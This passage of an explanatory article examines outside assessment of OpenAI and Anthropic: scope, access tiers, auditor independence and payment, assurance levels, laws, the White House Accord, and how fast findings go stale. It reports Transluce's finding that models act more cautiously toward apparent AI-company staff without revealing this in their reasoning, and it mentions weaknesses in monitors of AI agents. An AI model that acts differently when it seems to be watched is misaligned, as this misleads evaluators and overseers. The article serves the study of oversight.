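OpenAI's control over the scope of the assessments may matter more than the missing Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the one METR had proposed, and METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. thezvi points out that none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

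A small example shows why it matters who sets the scope. Suppose a developer has ten internal systems, two of them with serious faults, and assessors have time to examine three. If they choose at random, the chance that they examine at least one faulty system is

$$1 - \frac{8}{10}\cdot\frac{7}{9}\cdot\frac{6}{8} \approx 53\%.$$

If the developer knows where the faults are and chooses the systems itself, the chance can be zero. The assessors' report would be accurate in both cases. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the four subjects to hide something, and covert misbehaviour by models is an uncomfortable subject for a developer. But a reader can't rule out that the worst problems lie outside those four subjects.

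### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further with one assessor, METR. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it has started giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

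CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR doesn't need approval to publish. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what was removed. These terms are much closer to the Forum's conditions than OpenAI's are. Anthropic may have agreed to them under pressure. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what assessors could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

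METR's terms are the exception even at Anthropic, which is setting up three tiers of access, with only METR in the top tier. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that assessors in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge.

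SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Accenture, a large consulting firm, will also evaluate models. It announced a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so it would have trouble meeting the Forum's condition about other significant business. The heads of xAI and Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded assessment, which commits them to much less.

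Working with employees' tools may affect what assessors see. Researchers at Transluce reported in August that models behave differently depending on whom they seem to be talking to. Models tended to give employees of AI companies more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning. The effects were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognised the person. An embedded assessor who relies on conversation might therefore find a model slightly more careful than customers do, but could check for this difference if given access to records of ordinary use.

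### Who should choose and pay the assessors?

A certifier is more credible if someone other than the seller chooses it, but in all these arrangements the developer chooses the assessor. METR and Transluce take no fee from OpenAI, so they have no income from it to lose if they publish a harsh report. They could still lose their access, which an assessor needs as much as money, because a developer that dislikes a report can invite someone else next time.

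Goodfire's position is weaker. OpenAI pays it, and much of its work consists of helping OpenAI debug and improve its models. OpenAI also considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi describes, and Goodfire turned it down. That refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. Some of the 48 authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions.

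One possible model is the pool that paid pollution auditors in Gujarat. Developers would pay into a fund, and an independent body would assign assessors at random. But Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke, whereas very few people can find a weakness in a system that monitors AI agents. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Random assignment might therefore send a company an independent assessor who doesn't understand its systems, so the body would have to choose from a list of qualified organisations for each subject.

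Someone also has to check the assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the accountants who audit American public companies. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of how good the audits are.

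Repeating an assessment would help even if every assessor were honest, because comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose one assessor finds eight weaknesses and another, working independently, finds ten, including four of the first assessor's eight. The second assessor found half of the weaknesses the first had found. If the second also found half of all the weaknesses, there are about 20 in total. The two have found 14 between them, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because some weaknesses are harder for everyone to find. Nobody could make even this rough estimate from METR's three weeks at Anthropic, because only one person searched.

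### How much assurance can an audit give?

A buyer who reads that outsiders have assessed an AI company needs to know how much the assessors had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues grade this with four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for advanced AI |
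| AAL-2 | Risks across the whole company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More than AAL-2, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

METR's access at Anthropic seems to be a move towards AAL-2, because the team can examine practices across the company and compare what managers tell it with internal records. OpenAI's pilots give assessors unusually deep information about a few subjects but not about the company as a whole. Assessors could not rule out deliberate deception at either company. A developer could leave a system off the list it shows them or delete records before they arrive, and six people in a large company would have little chance of noticing.

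A higher level doesn't mean a safer product, either. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are poor.

### What laws and the White House Accord require

Illinois has the most direct legal requirement. Charnock and colleagues explain that its SB 315 requires large developers of advanced AI to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with one section of the law. That section also requires them to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Because the audit covers legal duties, a developer could pass it with a model that nobody has shown to be safe.

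In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The promise covers model evaluations, which outsiders can carry out through an API, so it doesn't by itself give anyone access to the company's internal systems.

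Two California bills from 2025 proposed state oversight of AI assessors. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state, which would collect complaints about them. SB 813, in its early drafts, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, just as borrowers have a reason to choose the most lenient bond-rating agency. How well the scheme worked would therefore depend on how strictly the state supervised the certifiers.

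Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to set up internal controls, have outside auditors or evaluators assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules about who qualifies as an assessor.

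Her objection is still sound. Ten days after her article appeared, OpenAI linked its pilots to the Accord, as ITPro reported. Anthropic had mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's much broader access. A customer who knows only that both companies honour the Accord can't tell these arrangements apart.

The consequences of a bad report are also unclear. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up under a regulator that could close them, whereas an AI developer faces its own board committee and bad publicity. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish a plan for dealing with each report's recommendations, and that assessors take serious concerns to a government body if the developer doesn't resolve them. Buyers could also apply pressure, but only if the reports were clear enough for them to compare developers.

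### How quickly does a finding go out of date?

Suppose that at random times, on average once every 30 days, a developer makes a change that could overturn a particular finding. The chance that the developer has made no such change after $t$ days is $e^{-t/30}$.

| Age of the finding | Chance that it still describes the current system |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 79% |
| 1 month | 37% |
| 3 months | 5% |

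At this rate, a developer that takes a month to review a report for redactions would usually publish a description of a system that no longer exists. An assessor who repeated the test every 90 days and published at once would have an up-to-date result for only about 29 of those days. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. With systems changing this fast, the quarterly report would mostly serve as a record, and the checks that assessors make between reports would be the useful work.

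The 30 days are only an illustration, and findings go out of date at different speeds. Measurements of one model's behaviour probably stay accurate for a few weeks, until the developer retrains the model or changes its instructions. Transluce's six-week pilot is almost as long as the seven weeks a leading AI model typically stays at the top. A list of weaknesses in a monitoring system is meant to help the developer fix them, and it goes out of date as soon as the developer does. But fixes can introduce new weaknesses, so someone has to test the system again.

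Findings about the company should stay valid for longer. If assessors learn that managers regularly overrule the safety team, or that nobody reads the alerts from a monitoring system, the company will probably develop its next model the same way. Brundage and colleagues would therefore examine governance and safety culture only periodically, monitor fast-changing systems automatically, and send assessors back after a new release or a serious incident. An annual audit like the one in Illinois works reasonably well for checking a company's habits but is far too slow for checking a model's behaviour, because the developer may replace the model several times between audits.
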